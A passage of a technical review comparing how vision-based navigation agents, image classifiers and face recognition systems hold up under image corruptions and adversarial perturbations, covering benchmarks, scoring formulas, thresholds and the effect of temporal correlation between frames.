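# Robustness of Vision-Based Navigation Agents to Input Perturbations, Compared with Image Classifiers and Face Recognition

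## The three tasks, the kinds of perturbation and the scores

Vision-based navigation means moving through a space using camera images. The system that does this, called a navigation agent, may be a wheeled robot or a simulated body in a digital copy of a real building. In most current research, it is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs one small movement, repeating this dozens or hundreds of times until it stops. Robustness is the degree to which such a system keeps working when something disturbs its images, such as dirt on the lens, a dim room, or a pattern that an attacker has computed to disrupt it. Much of the research on robustness concerns systems that analyze single images, mainly image classifiers and face recognition, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a system that moves.

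A classifier receives a photograph of a living room, computes a score for each of, say, 1,000 kinds of object, and outputs the name with the highest score, such as "television". A face verifier receives two photographs, turns each into a long list of numbers, and measures how similar the lists are. If the similarity is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.40, it outputs "same person", and a perturbation changes the answer only if it pushes the similarity across the threshold. Both tasks are static, meaning that the output has no effect on the next input, so a smudge that turns "television" into "microwave" affects only that one answer.

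A navigation agent might start in the bedroom of a flat with the word "television" as its goal. Its first image shows a wardrobe. It turns left until it sees a doorway, goes through and chooses one end of the hall. When it sees the television across the living room, it walks up to it and stops. If the smudge hides the doorway, the agent may turn right instead, and the images it receives after that will differ from those it would otherwise have received.

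### PointNav, ObjectNav and VLN

Researchers once tested agents under many incompatible rules. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried to standardize these rules in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, which distinguished between goals that are points, objects and areas. Navigating to a point and navigating to an object became standard tasks.

In PointNav the goal is a pair of coordinates, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) specified the task in *Habitat*, a simulation platform that many later experiments use. The agent is a cylinder 20 centimetres wide. It can go forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal after at most 500 actions. It may have a colour camera, a depth camera (which measures the distance to the surface behind each pixel),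 both or neither. It always has an idealised position and compass sensor that gives the distance and direction to the goal, so it needs the cameras mainly to find a way round walls and furniture. With depth images and this sensor, the best agents succeed in 99.6% of episodes. *Simple but Effective* (2021) describes this version of the task as solved, but notes that baseline agents are ineffective without the sensor.

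In ObjectNav, the goal is a kind of object instead of a set of coordinates. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) proposed four conditions for success. The agent must issue the stop action, stand where its body fits, be close to the object's surface (the paper suggested starting with one metre), and have the object in view or be able to bring it into view by turning. The paper recommended colour, depth and position sensors, but the agents in *ROBUSTNAV* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021), a test of navigation under image corruption, looked for twelve kinds of object, including televisions, with cameras alone. Agents rely on images more in ObjectNav than in PointNav because they need them to recognise the goal as well as to move around.

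Vision-and-language navigation (VLN) gives the agent a written route, for instance to leave the bedroom, pass the sofa and wait by the window. In the first version, *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017), the agent jumped between fixed viewpoints metres apart, and a route took four to six jumps. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) moved the task into continuous space, where an average route takes about 56 small actions. Its agents had colour and depth cameras but no information about their own position. Some recent agents have even less input. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test that covers both VLN and ObjectNav, included two VLN agents that work from colour images without depth, maps or position. Disturbing the colour image therefore affects all the information these agents have about their surroundings.

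### States, observations and memory

Unlike in static tasks, the agent's actions in these tasks affect what it observes next. At step t the world is in a state sₜ, which includes the layout of the flat and the agent's position and heading. The camera produces an observation oₜ. The policy π, the agent's rule for acting, assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent chooses an action aₜ based on these probabilities. The world then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the camera produces oₜ₊₁. An episode is one run of this loop from start to stop.

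During training the agent also receives a reward rₜ after each action. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a typical one: the number of metres by which the step shortened the remaining route, minus 0.01 for the time spent, plus 10 at a successful end. A step of 25 centimetres straight along the shortest route thus earns 0.24. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

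where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Consistent Attack* (Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues, 2022), which optimised a single disturbance for a whole route, described navigation in this way and used the camera image as the state. This keeps the algebra short, but it is a simplification because an image shows only part of the state, a limitation called partial observability. Two hotel corridors can look identical and lead to different places, and no single image shows what is behind the agent. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* instead used the agent's pose as the state and treated the image as what the agent sees from that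 pose.

An agent therefore needs memory. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested PointNav agents that had no camera, only a position and compass sensor. With memory, these agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes in buildings they had never been in. With memory limited to the latest reading, success fell to almost zero. The policy is therefore more accurately written as π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g), where g is the goal. A disturbance δₜ replaces oₜ with oₜ + δₜ and affects the state of the environment only through the actions the agent then takes. But a disturbed image can stay in memory and influence those actions long after the disturbance ends.

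### Corruptions, adversarial perturbations and the norm ball

A perturbation is any change to the input image that does not alter the correct answer or route. A corruption is a perturbation that arises without an adversary. Common examples are blur, sensor noise, poor light and drops on the lens, and Jiang and colleagues add depth camera faults, such as missing readings on glass surfaces. An adversarial perturbation is one that someone has chosen to make the system fail. It may be different for every image or, as with Ying and colleagues, a single universal pattern for all images. Wheel slip and broken motors are not perturbations under this definition, because they change the effect of an action rather than the input image.

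The definition does not guarantee that the task remains possible. If every frame is black, the correct route is the same as before, but an agent with only a camera cannot find it. So it matters how large the change is. For corruptions, experimenters usually set a severity: Kang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OODFace*, a test of face recognition, used five levels for each kind. For adversarial perturbations the usual limit is a norm ball, the set of all changes δ whose size, by some measure, is at most ε:

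B_p(0, ε) = { δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε }.

For example, adding δ = (+8, −8, +3, 0) to a grey image of four pixels with brightness 100, 120, 130 and 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, gives 108, 112, 133 and 200. The maximum norm (p = ∞) counts only the largest change, which is 8, so δ lies just inside the ball of radius ε = 8. The Euclidean norm (p = 2) is the square root of 64 + 64 + 9, about 11.7, so δ lies outside the Euclidean ball of radius 8.

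A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, three per pixel. Changing each value by 8 gives a perturbation with a maximum norm of 8 but a Euclidean norm of about 3,547, so a value of ε can be interpreted only if the norm and the image size are known. Most corruptions are too large to fit within a small ε. For example, a splash of mud can change a few hundred pixels by 150 each, far beyond the limits attackers ordinarily use, although a person can easily see past it.

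### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the usual score for classifiers and face verifiers, is the share of images or pairs with the right output. Its nearest counterpart in navigation is the success rate (SR), the share of episodes in which the agent stops at the goal. The allowed distance from the goal is 20 centimetres in Habitat's PointNav, 36 centimetres in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022), about a metre in ObjectNav and typically three metres in VLN, according to *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026).

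SR ignores detours, so Anderson and colleagues introduced success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. If the shortest route to a television is 8 metres, an agent that walks 10 metres and stops at the television scores 1 × 8/10 = 0.8. In a second episode from the same place, the agent again walks 10 metres but stops 2 metres short of the television, so it scores 0. Over the two episodes, SR is 0.5 and SPL is 0.4.

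Batra and colleagues list several known faults of SPL. An agent that narrowly misses the goal scores zero, the same as one that never leaves the start. SPL also doesn't penalize turning on the spot, and it can't be compared between datasets with different route lengths. A variant, SoftSPL, replaces Sᵢ with the share of the starting distance that the agent has covered by the end, which gives the failed episode (1 − 2/8) × 8/10 = 0.6. Both scores treat the shortest path as perfect, but *DD-PPO* (2019) points out that finding this path requires a map, which the agent doesn't have. For ObjectNav, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) leave SPL out of their main results in *StopWatch* because they consider the shortest path an unfair reference for a search.

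Their work also shows how much SR can depend on the final action. One of their agents, searching for kinds of object that had not been goals in training, came within 25 centimetres of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. A perturbation could lower such an agent's SR by disrupting its decision to stop, even if it found its way just as well.

Even a perfect agent may not reach 100%. Liu and colleagues tested the exploration program that had produced their training examples, which works from correct information about the scene. The official scoring of one ObjectNav test credited it with success in 72% of episodes, and their corrected scoring in 96%. Most of the gap came from objects labelled with another name, such as a couch labelled "sofa". In VLN, *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) reports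 that 99 of 3,669 episodes have no path to the goal.

### Floors and relative drops

The score expected from random guessing also differs between tasks. It is 0.1% for classifying images into 1,000 classes and 50% for face pairs split equally between matches and non-matches. In navigation it is usually close to zero, because a long series of random moves has to end in the right place. *POMP++* (2021) gives this score for ObjectNav, and the papers that introduced the other tasks give theirs.

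| Test | Policy that ignores the images | Correct or successful |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, 1,000 equally common classes | random class | 0.1% |
| Face verification, balanced pairs | coin toss | 50% |
| PointNav in Habitat, smaller buildings (Savva and colleagues) | random moves, with automatic stop at the goal | 3% |
| ObjectNav in Habitat (*POMP++*) | random walk | 0.5% |
| VLN between fixed viewpoints (*Vision-and-Language Navigation*) | random heading, then five moves forward | 13.2% |
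| VLN in continuous space (Krantz and colleagues) | random actions | 3% |

The 13.2% is an exception because the agent moves along a network of viewpoints, where it cannot get stuck on a chair, routes are only a few jumps long, and anywhere within three metres of the goal counts as reaching it.

In the same PointNav test where random moves scored 3%, an agent that Savva and colleagues trained without a camera succeeded in 62% of episodes by heading for the goal's coordinates and feeling its way along walls. Their agent with a colour camera succeeded in 64%. If such an agent loses little performance when its images deteriorate, the most likely reason is that it made little use of them. In continuous VLN, where no sensor reports the agent's position, the agent that Krantz and colleagues trained without vision scored 0%.

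Because the starting levels differ so much, researchers often report the relative drop,

D = (clean score − perturbed score) / clean score.

Kang and colleagues call this formula relative corruption error and use it for face recognition. Jiang and colleagues use its complement, the share of the clean score that an agent retains. Results from Chattopadhyay and colleagues show why a relative measure helps. Severe defocus blur lowered the SR of their colour-camera agents from 98.8% to 75.9% in PointNav and from 31.1% to 5.0% in ObjectNav. The losses are similar in percentage points, 23 and 26, but the relative drops are 23% in PointNav and 84% in ObjectNav.

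Relative drop (D) corrects only for the starting level. A face verifier that falls from 99% to 50% is performing at chance, yet its D is only 49%, whereas a classifier that falls to chance has a D of almost 100%. Dividing the drop by the clean score minus the floor raises the verifier's 49% to 100%. For navigation, this requires choosing a floor, and in PointNav the choice between 3% and 62% changes the result greatly. Relative drop is also unreliable for weak agents. An agent with 4 successes in 100 episodes has a relative drop of 25% if it loses one of them, which could easily happen by chance, and Jiang and colleagues caution that their retention score saturates for agents near the floor. The formula also doesn't correct for the same perturbation being more severe in one task than another. Blur of a given strength may hide the print on a book but leave a doorway clearly visible.

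Studies of attacks often use the attack success rate instead, which is the share of originally successful cases that fail under the perturbation. It can differ from the relative drop in SR because a perturbation can also turn failures into successes. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes without a perturbation, it might fail in 12 of those 60 with it but succeed in 3 episodes it had failed before, because a wrong turn happened to lead past the goal. Its SR would then fall from 60% to 51%, a relative drop of 15%, while the attack success rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%.

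## Robustness of a single prediction in image classifiers and face recognition

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Researchers who test classifiers mostly use one of two definitions of robustness. The first is average accuracy over a set of corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wrote as

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

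Here f is the classifier, x is an image from the test distribution D, y is its correct label, and c is a corruption from a set C. In practice, researchers apply each chosen corruption to every test image and compute the share of correct answers.

The second is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set, usually a norm ball of radius ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on this definition. As a formula it is

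E_{(x,y)∼D} [ min_{‖δ‖_p ≤ ε} 1{ f(x + δ) = y } ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. One harmful δ is enough to make an image count as a failure.

Suppose a classifier is tested on four photographs with two allowed perturbations, A and B. A makes it mislabel only the first photograph, and B makes it mislabel only the second. Average accuracy is 75%, because the classifier gets three of the four photographs right under either perturbation. Robust accuracy is 50%, because an attacker can use A on the first photograph and B on the second. An attacker limited to a universal perturbation, meaning the same one for every photograph, could only bring accuracy down to 75%. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula for adversarial robustness puts the minimum in front of the probability, so taken literally it describes this weaker attacker.

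Both definitions score each image separately, so the order of the test images doesn't affect either score. The frames of a navigation episode can't be reordered, because each frame depends on the agent's earlier actions.

Average accuracy is easy to compute, but robust accuracy requires a search through all the allowed perturbations, and Croce and colleagues note that an exact answer is computationally intractable in general. Researchers therefore estimate robust accuracy by running an attack, which typically uses the classifier's gradients to find the pixel changes that increase its error fastest. If the attack fails, the image counts as robust, but a better attack might have succeeded, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. In *Adversarial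 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one classifier labelled 48.4% of 1,000 images correctly under a standard gradient attack, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack.

### Classifiers under corruption

For years the standard test of average accuracy was ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it from the validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption is applied at five severities, so each photograph has 75 corrupted versions.

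Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network:

CE_c = Σₛ E_{s,c} / Σₛ E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}.

E_{s,c} is the error rate under corruption c at severity s. Suppose a classifier's error rates in fog, from the mildest level to the most severe, are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50, 65, 80, 90 and 95%. The classifier's rates sum to 250 and AlexNet's to 380, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 250/380, or about 66%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption errors for all 15 corruptions.

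A classifier can have a low mCE because it makes few errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also proposed a relative version, which subtracts the clean error rate from the error rate at each severity before comparing the classifier with AlexNet. If the clean error rates in the example are 24% for the classifier and 43.5% for AlexNet, fog adds 130 and 162.5 percentage points respectively, summed over the severities, a ratio of 80%. By the relative measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets, even though ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, had an mCE of 76.7% and about half of AlexNet's clean error.

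They also made ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which, for example, a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score is how often the classifier's label changes from one frame to the next. The sequences look a little like video, but they are fixed in advance, so the classifier's answers don't affect them.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because the test was meant to measure how classifiers handle unfamiliar images. Training on web images has undermined that purpose. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and snowy pictures like those in ImageNet-C when they looked in LAION-400M, a large web collection. They argue that recent models may score well on ImageNet-C because their training data included similar corruptions, and that their scores are therefore weak evidence of how they handle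 new ones.

They then designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures or covering it with stickers. Choosing among only 16 categories, a large vision model identified 99.8% of clean images, but 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images with stickers. After training on the distortions, it identified 80.6% and 67.4%. The distorted images therefore still contained much of the information needed to identify them, but the model could not use it before this training.

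People also found these images hard when Li and colleagues showed them to 19 participants, at 2.5 seconds per image. The best model far outperformed the best participant on stickers, overlaid shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, but participants beat every model when the most severe distortion had broken the picture into vertical lines. The models and participants also tended to fail on different images, so how bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a model will get it wrong.

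The same is true of vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven open-weight models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, in 133 corrupted settings. Its main results average nine of these models. On MMBench, a test in which many questions require the image, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points and mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. The worst settings, which resampled or warped the image, lowered it by up to 34 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the models divide an image into small patches. Warping scrambles the shapes within and between patches, while darkening leaves them in place.

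Some of Saxena and colleagues' 133 settings may change the correct answer, in which case they are not perturbations. Turning the image upside down lowered the score by 10.3 points and mirroring it lowered the score by 6.9, but they kept the original answer key. If a question asks which object is on the left, a model that describes the mirrored image correctly is marked wrong.

Saxena and colleagues also measured how well each model did without any image. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with the images and 42.0% without them, a gain of 48.2 points. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of reasoning, the images added only 11.9 points on average. Saxena and colleagues divide the loss from a corruption by this gain and call the result relative corruption error, a name Kang and colleagues use for the relative drop. Dividing by the gain helps avoid mistaking a model that makes little use of the images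 for a robust one, which is also a risk with PointNav agents.

The ratio becomes unstable when the images contribute little to the score. The smallest Qwen model appeared to improve under corruption on MMMU-Pro, with an average relative error of −6.8%. The images added only 7.1 points to its score, so the improvement was about half a point, or two to three of the 532 questions.

### Classifiers under attack

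*RobustBench* limits the change to each colour value, on a 0–255 scale, to at most 4 for ImageNet and at most 8 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images in ten classes. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that give random answers, block gradients or run an optimisation for each image, because these often make the standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust.

Progress on the leaderboard has been slow. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 75.28% by July 2026, when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary classifiers. The best ImageNet model labelled 78.80% of images correctly when they were clean and 62.12% under attack. The newest entry dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect later work.

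These models also make more mistakes on clean images. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached 91.0% accuracy, about 12 points more than the most robust model. Part of this difference comes from the networks' architectures. Among models with the same architecture, the robust ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

Architecture and size do not determine robustness, however. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* lists two classifiers with the same architecture and 87.8 million parameters each. Their accuracies differ by about four points on clean images (75.3% and 79.1%) but by about 14 points under AutoAttack (38.8% and 53.1%).

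### Embeddings, thresholds and two kinds of error

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the usual steps in face verification. A detector finds the face, and an alignment step rotates and scales it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then turns the aligned face into an embedding, the list of numbers that the verifier compares. Even for clean photographs, adding alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early deep face model, from 98.87% to 99.63%.

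The verifier usually compares two embeddings z₁ and z₂ by the cosine of the angle between them,

s = (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖),

and accepts the pair if s is at least a threshold τ. It can go wrong in two ways. A false match occurs when two different people score above τ, and a false non-match when two photographs of the same person score below it. Raising τ makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

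To set τ, an operator chooses an acceptable false match rate, such as 1%, then compares many pairs of photographs of different people and sets τ to the similarity that only 1% of the pairs exceed. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, did this with 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. For MobileFace, a small recognition model, the threshold was 0.288 when the system aligned and cropped the faces and 0.402 when it used the whole photographs. Whole photographs of different people resemble each other more because they share backgrounds and framing.

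A threshold is therefore valid only for the preparation steps used to set it, but researchers often copy thresholds from earlier papers. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined thirteen published methods for altering photographs to defeat face recognition. Ten of the methods used the same four thresholds, one for each of four recognition models. With whole photographs, these thresholds produced false match rates of 2.3% to 5.4% instead of the intended 1%.

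The threshold also affects how robust the system is. For the earlier pair, with a similarity of 0.62 and a threshold of 0.40, a perturbation must lower the similarity by more than 0.22 to cause an error. At a threshold of 0.55, it must lower it by only a little more than 0.07. With the same neural network, a stricter threshold makes the system more vulnerable to perturbations that hide an identity and less vulnerable to those that imitate one.

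### Face recognition under corruption

Kang and colleagues tested 19 face recognition models and three commercial services under 20 corruptions and 10 changes of appearance. Their main test uses Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 6,000 pairs of photographs on which most recent models are almost perfect. The table shows four of the models. Its last column averages only the ten appearance changes, while Kang and colleagues' published averages for these changes also include the clean images.

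| Model | Clean | 20 corruptions | Defocus blur | Salt-and-pepper noise | 10 appearance changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (2015) | 99.23% | 92.51% | 94.30% | 76.74% | 95.71% |
| ArcFace (2019) | 99.50% | 95.16% | 88.31% | 88.90% | 96.55% |
| AdaFace (2022) | 99.83% | 95.20% | 87.34% | 87.13% | 97.23% |
| TopoFR (2024) | 99.78% | 92.49% | 85.53% | 70.70% | 96.90% |

TopoFR is among the best models on clean photographs, but under corruption it does no better on average than FaceNet, which is nine years older. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, reduces its accuracy to 70.70%. Guessing would give 50%, so TopoFR loses 58% of its advantage over chance. Kang and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean photographs is a poor predictor of robustness to corruption.

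The appearance changes lowered accuracy less, and part of the drop may not reflect a weakness in the models. Kang and colleagues used generative image editing to change age, expression and head pose. TopoFR's accuracy was between 96.08% and 96.54% under all eight of these edits, though they ranged from opening the mouth to aging the face. Similar losses from such different edits suggest that the editing itself sometimes made a face look like someone else's. Makeup and accessories, which Kang and colleagues added by other methods, each lowered TopoFR's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

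The test was also easier for the 19 models than practical use would be, because Kang and colleagues detected and aligned the faces before corrupting the images. The models never had to find a face in a noisy picture. Accuracy combines false matches with false non-matches, so the results don't show whether noise would mostly lock out legitimate users or let in strangers.

Kang and colleagues also tested general vision-language models on corrupted face pairs. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, scored 98.98%, while two open models scored close to chance. The three scores match 97, 51 and 49 correct answers out of 98, so the test may have been very small.

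Another part of the benchmark uses YouTube Faces, a collection of 3,425 videos that are between 48 and 6,070 frames long. It takes only the central frame of each video and forms 5,000 pairs from these frames. This part therefore also tests single images, and it can't show whether a system that misjudges one frame would do better on the frames around it.

### When the system refuses to answer

The commercial services had to find the faces themselves and often returned "No face detected", which Kang and colleagues count as a rejection. The table gives averages over the 20 corruptions of LFW. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of rejections and correct answers.

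| Service | Refused | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliyun | 35.31% | 64.27% | 0.42% | 99.17% |
| iFLYTEK | 25.68% | 69.72% | 4.60% | 93.05% |
| Tencent | 19.94% | 78.61% | 1.45% | 96.56% |

Kang and colleagues report that Aliyun was 94.47% accurate on the cases it accepted. Their average includes the clean images and counts Aliyun's accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise as zero, although Aliyun refused every image with that noise and so had no accepted cases to judge. Its accuracy across the other 19 corruptions is 99.17%. Kang and colleagues name Tencent as the most accurate service on accepted cases, but without the artificial zero it is Aliyun.

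The overall figure of 64.27% can be misleading too, because it counts every refusal as an error. With Gaussian noise, Aliyun refused to answer in 89.96% of cases and was right in 99.17% of the rest, so its overall accuracy was (1 − 0.8996) × 99.17%, or about 10%. A coin toss would have a higher overall accuracy, 50%, but would give a wrong answer in the other half of cases, whereas Aliyun gave a wrong answer in fewer than one in a thousand.

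Accuracy on accepted cases excludes refusals, and overall accuracy counts them as wrong answers. In most applications, a refusal is bad, but less so than a wrong answer. If a wrong answer has a penalty of 1 and a refusal has a penalty of r, the average penalty per hundred cases is 0.42 + 35.31r for Aliyun and 1.45 + 19.94r for Tencent. These are equal when r is about 0.07, so Aliyun is the better choice only if a refusal is less than about one fifteenth as bad as a wrong answer.

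The effect of a refusal depends on what happens next. A phone can ask for its passcode, and a border gate can send the traveller to an officer. Taking another photograph helps if sudden movement blurred the first, but probably not if it is still snowing. When a camera is used to find people on a watch list, a refusal may let the person walk past unnoticed. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore count "no face found" as a success for someone trying to avoid recognition.

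A service can also refuse too rarely. Tencent accepted 14% of the cases with salt-and-pepper noise and was right on only 66.59% of those it accepted. Refusing them too would have been better if a refusal is less than a third as harmful as an error.

Classifiers could refuse images too, but *RobustBench* gives credit only for the correct label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticised this kind of evaluation and found that even simple detectors recognised almost all images perturbed by AutoAttack at the limit of 8/255. A system with such a detector could reject these images, which makes the leaderboard's attack less threatening in practice. However, an attacker who knows about the detector can look for perturbations that deceive both it and the classifier, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can provoke refusals.

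### Adversarial perturbations of faces

An attacker may want a face recognition system to miss a match, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, or to make a false one, which they call impersonation. Obfuscation requires lowering the similarity between two photographs of the same person below the match threshold, and impersonation requires raising the similarity between photographs of two different people above it. An attacker who can't edit the image file may wear a printed pattern or specially made glasses instead.

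The preparation steps that cause so many refusals can also weaken an attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues perturbed 1,000 photographs to prevent recognition, changing each colour value by at most 16. They computed the perturbations using three recognition models and tested them on a fourth, repeating this so that each of the four models was tested once. An attack succeeded if the tested model no longer matched a photograph to its unperturbed original. With whole photographs as input, a standard attack succeeded in 54.8% of cases. When the system first detected, aligned and cropped the faces in the same files, the success rate fell to 24.4%.

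Most of this loss came from resampling, the step that computes a smaller image from the pixels of the original, and little came from cropping away part of the perturbation. The attack had produced a fine pattern that worked for one particular way of resampling. Moving the sampling points by half a pixel of the smaller image, a change that a person would hardly see, lowered the attack's success rate against one model by 55.5 percentage points. A smoother perturbation concentrated on the face was much less sensitive, and its success rate fell only from 92.9% to 86.0% when the system aligned the faces.

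Alignment is still a weak defence, because the attacker can take it into account. When Parlayıcı and colleagues included alignment in the optimisation, the standard attack succeeded in 74.6% of cases against the full system. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact detector either, since perturbations optimised with one detector also worked with another. The detector can matter more for attacks computed on cropped faces. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) tested three attacks with seven detectors and four resizing methods. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite its finding that the choice of detector matters, and explain the difference from their own result by noting that it did not align the faces.

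Copied thresholds distort the results further, in opposite directions for the two kinds of attack. A threshold that is too low makes it harder for an attack to avoid a match and easier for one to produce a false match. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran two published impersonation methods with the usual copied thresholds and measured success rates of 30.2% and 31.6%. With thresholds suited to the input, the rates fell to 14.1% and 14.7%, so more than half of the apparent success had come from the copied thresholds.

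Thresholds may also help explain why some defended models resist attacks better than others. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), an attack failed against adversarially trained face models but worked against one mathematically certified as robust to small perturbations. The paper suggests this is partly because the adversarially trained models had much higher thresholds. Attackers can also use semantic attacks, which alter recognisable features of a face. *StyleAT* (2026) trains face models against these attacks while trying to preserve accuracy on clean photographs.

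### How classifiers and face systems differ

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, and a perturbation causes an error when another label's score exceeds the correct label's score. A face verifier has no such list and can compare people who were not in its training data. Its errors depend on a threshold that the operator can change without retraining the network. Robust accuracy at a given ε therefore describes a classifier fairly completely, but a report on a face verifier should also give the threshold, the false match rate and the preparation steps.

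The two kinds of system also seem sensitive to different corruptions. Zoom blur, the streaking from a camera moving quickly towards its subject, was one of the most harmful corruptions for the vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested. At high severity it removed about a quarter of what the images contributed on MMBench. It was almost harmless to TopoFR, whose accuracy under zoom blur averaged 99.12%. Shot noise, the grain that appears in dim light, lowered TopoFR's score by 18 points on average but the Qwen models' scores by only about 5, even at high severity. The two benchmarks define severity levels differently, so the losses are not directly comparable in size. But zoom blur did more harm than shot noise to the Qwen models and far less to TopoFR, so a ranking of corruptions from one static task may not hold even for another static task.

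## What temporal correlation between observations means

A navigation agent receives its images in sequence, and each one is usually related to the one before. Researchers call this temporal correlation, but the term covers three different relations:

- Frame similarity: neighbouring clean images look alike, because little changes in a fraction of a second.
- Persistence: the perturbation in one frame resembles the perturbation in the next. A scratch marks every frame in the same place, whereas a sensor produces new random noise each time.
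- Action dependence: what the system does after one frame affects what the next frame shows.

Any of these can occur without the others, as four examples show.

| Setting | Do neighbouring clean frames look alike? | A perturbation that can persist | Does the system's output affect later frames? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed security camera | Almost always | Cobweb on the lens | No |
| Video of a face | Usually, until the person turns away | Smear on the phone's lens | No |
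| Recorded drive | Usually, less so at speed or in bends | Dirt on the windscreen | No |
| Moving robot | Usually, less so when it turns | Scratched lens | Yes |

The frames in a recorded drive depend on how the original driver steered. If a new driving model processes the recording and outputs "turn left" where the driver went straight, the next frame still shows the car going straight. The model's mistakes affect later frames only when the model itself drives the car.

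A small change in use can create action dependence in the other settings too. A security camera that swivels to follow people determines its next view. A face verifier that rejects a blurred photograph and prompts for another also influences its next input, though only briefly.

A persistent perturbation can cause intermittent errors. A scratch on the lens, for example, may hide a doorway in one frame and a patch of bare wall in the next. New noise in each frame can also cause the same error many times in a row if the system's confidence about the scene was already low. Evaluations should therefore measure how errors cluster.

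### Similar frames, different labels

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured how often classifiers fail on frames that look almost the same. They picked one frame at random from each video, the anchor, and took up to ten frames on either side of it, or about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators then compared the neighbours with their anchors and removed those that looked different or had the wrong label. They rejected about 19% of the pairs, so even frames this close together are not always alike. This left 3,139 sets of similar frames, 1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,030 in YTBB-Robust.

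The score counts a set as correct only if the classifier gets the worst neighbour right:

(1/N) Σᵢ min_{b ∈ N(aᵢ)} 1{ f(b) = yᵢ },

where N(aᵢ) is the set of frames similar to anchor aᵢ, and yᵢ is its label. As Shankar and colleagues point out, this is robust accuracy with real neighbouring frames in place of a norm ball. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 67.5% of anchors correctly but only 52.5% of worst neighbours. Training it on video frames raised both figures but left the gap at 15 percentage points. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed images didn't close the gap either, which suggests that video compression was not the main cause.

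*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* introduced CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and repeated the test with newer classifiers.

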